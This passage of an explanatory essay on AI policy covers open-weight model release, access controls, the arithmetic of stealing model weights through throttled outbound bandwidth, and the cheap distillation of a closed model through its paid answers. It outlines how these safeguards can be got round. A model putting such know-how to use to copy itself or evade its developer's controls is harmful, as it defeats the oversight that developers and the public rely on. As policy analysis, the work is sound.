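Anyone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model, not only a state, does so without a provider. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer can't trace misuse to its source, and that a safety fix reaches only users who choose to install it. Developers can release a closed model's weights later, but they can't undo the release. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious limits on dangerous abilities before an open release, since the developer will have few ways to correct a mistake.

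Goemans and colleagues warn that strict controls on closed models can also push misusers towards open ones. Access controls on closed models may therefore delay misuse by only a few months for tasks that open models can nearly do, since open models soon catch up. The delay should be longer for the hardest exploits, where open models have been much further behind.

Open weights also avoid some problems that access controls create for defenders. A hospital can investigate a break-in without sending patient records to an AI company, and a security team doesn't need anyone's approval to study a flaw. When it launched Fairwind, Google argued in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that smaller open models might struggle with complex repairs and leave teams to build their own tools. Google was promoting Fairwind as an alternative, but its point about complex repairs fits the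 weaker results of open models on long tasks.

A provider can control access to a closed model only as long as nobody steals the weights. Theft is hard partly because the files are so large. At 800 gigabytes, a model the size of DeepSeek's would take about 18 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. If the developer limited outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights to 1 megabit a second, copying would take 74 days, giving the developer far longer to notice. This limit wouldn't stop an insider from carrying the data out on a disk, so developers also have to restrict who can access the weights.

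Weight security matters most against states and the most capable criminal groups, because few others could steal a leading model. A single theft would undo the refusals, identity checks and monitoring. Developers have good reason to keep their defences secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they would work.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can transfer some of a closed model's ability to another model without anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic reports finding large-scale attempts to distill Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It warns that the developers could release those models without suitable safeguards. This is why Fable has a separate classifier for distillation.

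The answers can be cheap to collect. At Fable's launch price, 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $500 in output charges, and 100,000 would cost $50,000. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on the larger set once would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $1,000 of chip time at the prices given earlier. This much compute is far below every legal threshold and below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's proposed treaty would start monitoring. If anything stops this kind of copying, it will probably be a control on access to the original model.

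Filters on dangerous topics only partly solve the problem. If Opus 4.8 answers every flagged hacking request, the copied model can't learn Fable's hacking skills directly from those answers. But Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in programming and reasoning, and a customer can collect examples of both from harmless work. How much ability would transfer this way is unclear. Anthropic hasn't published a measurement, and it also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its models.
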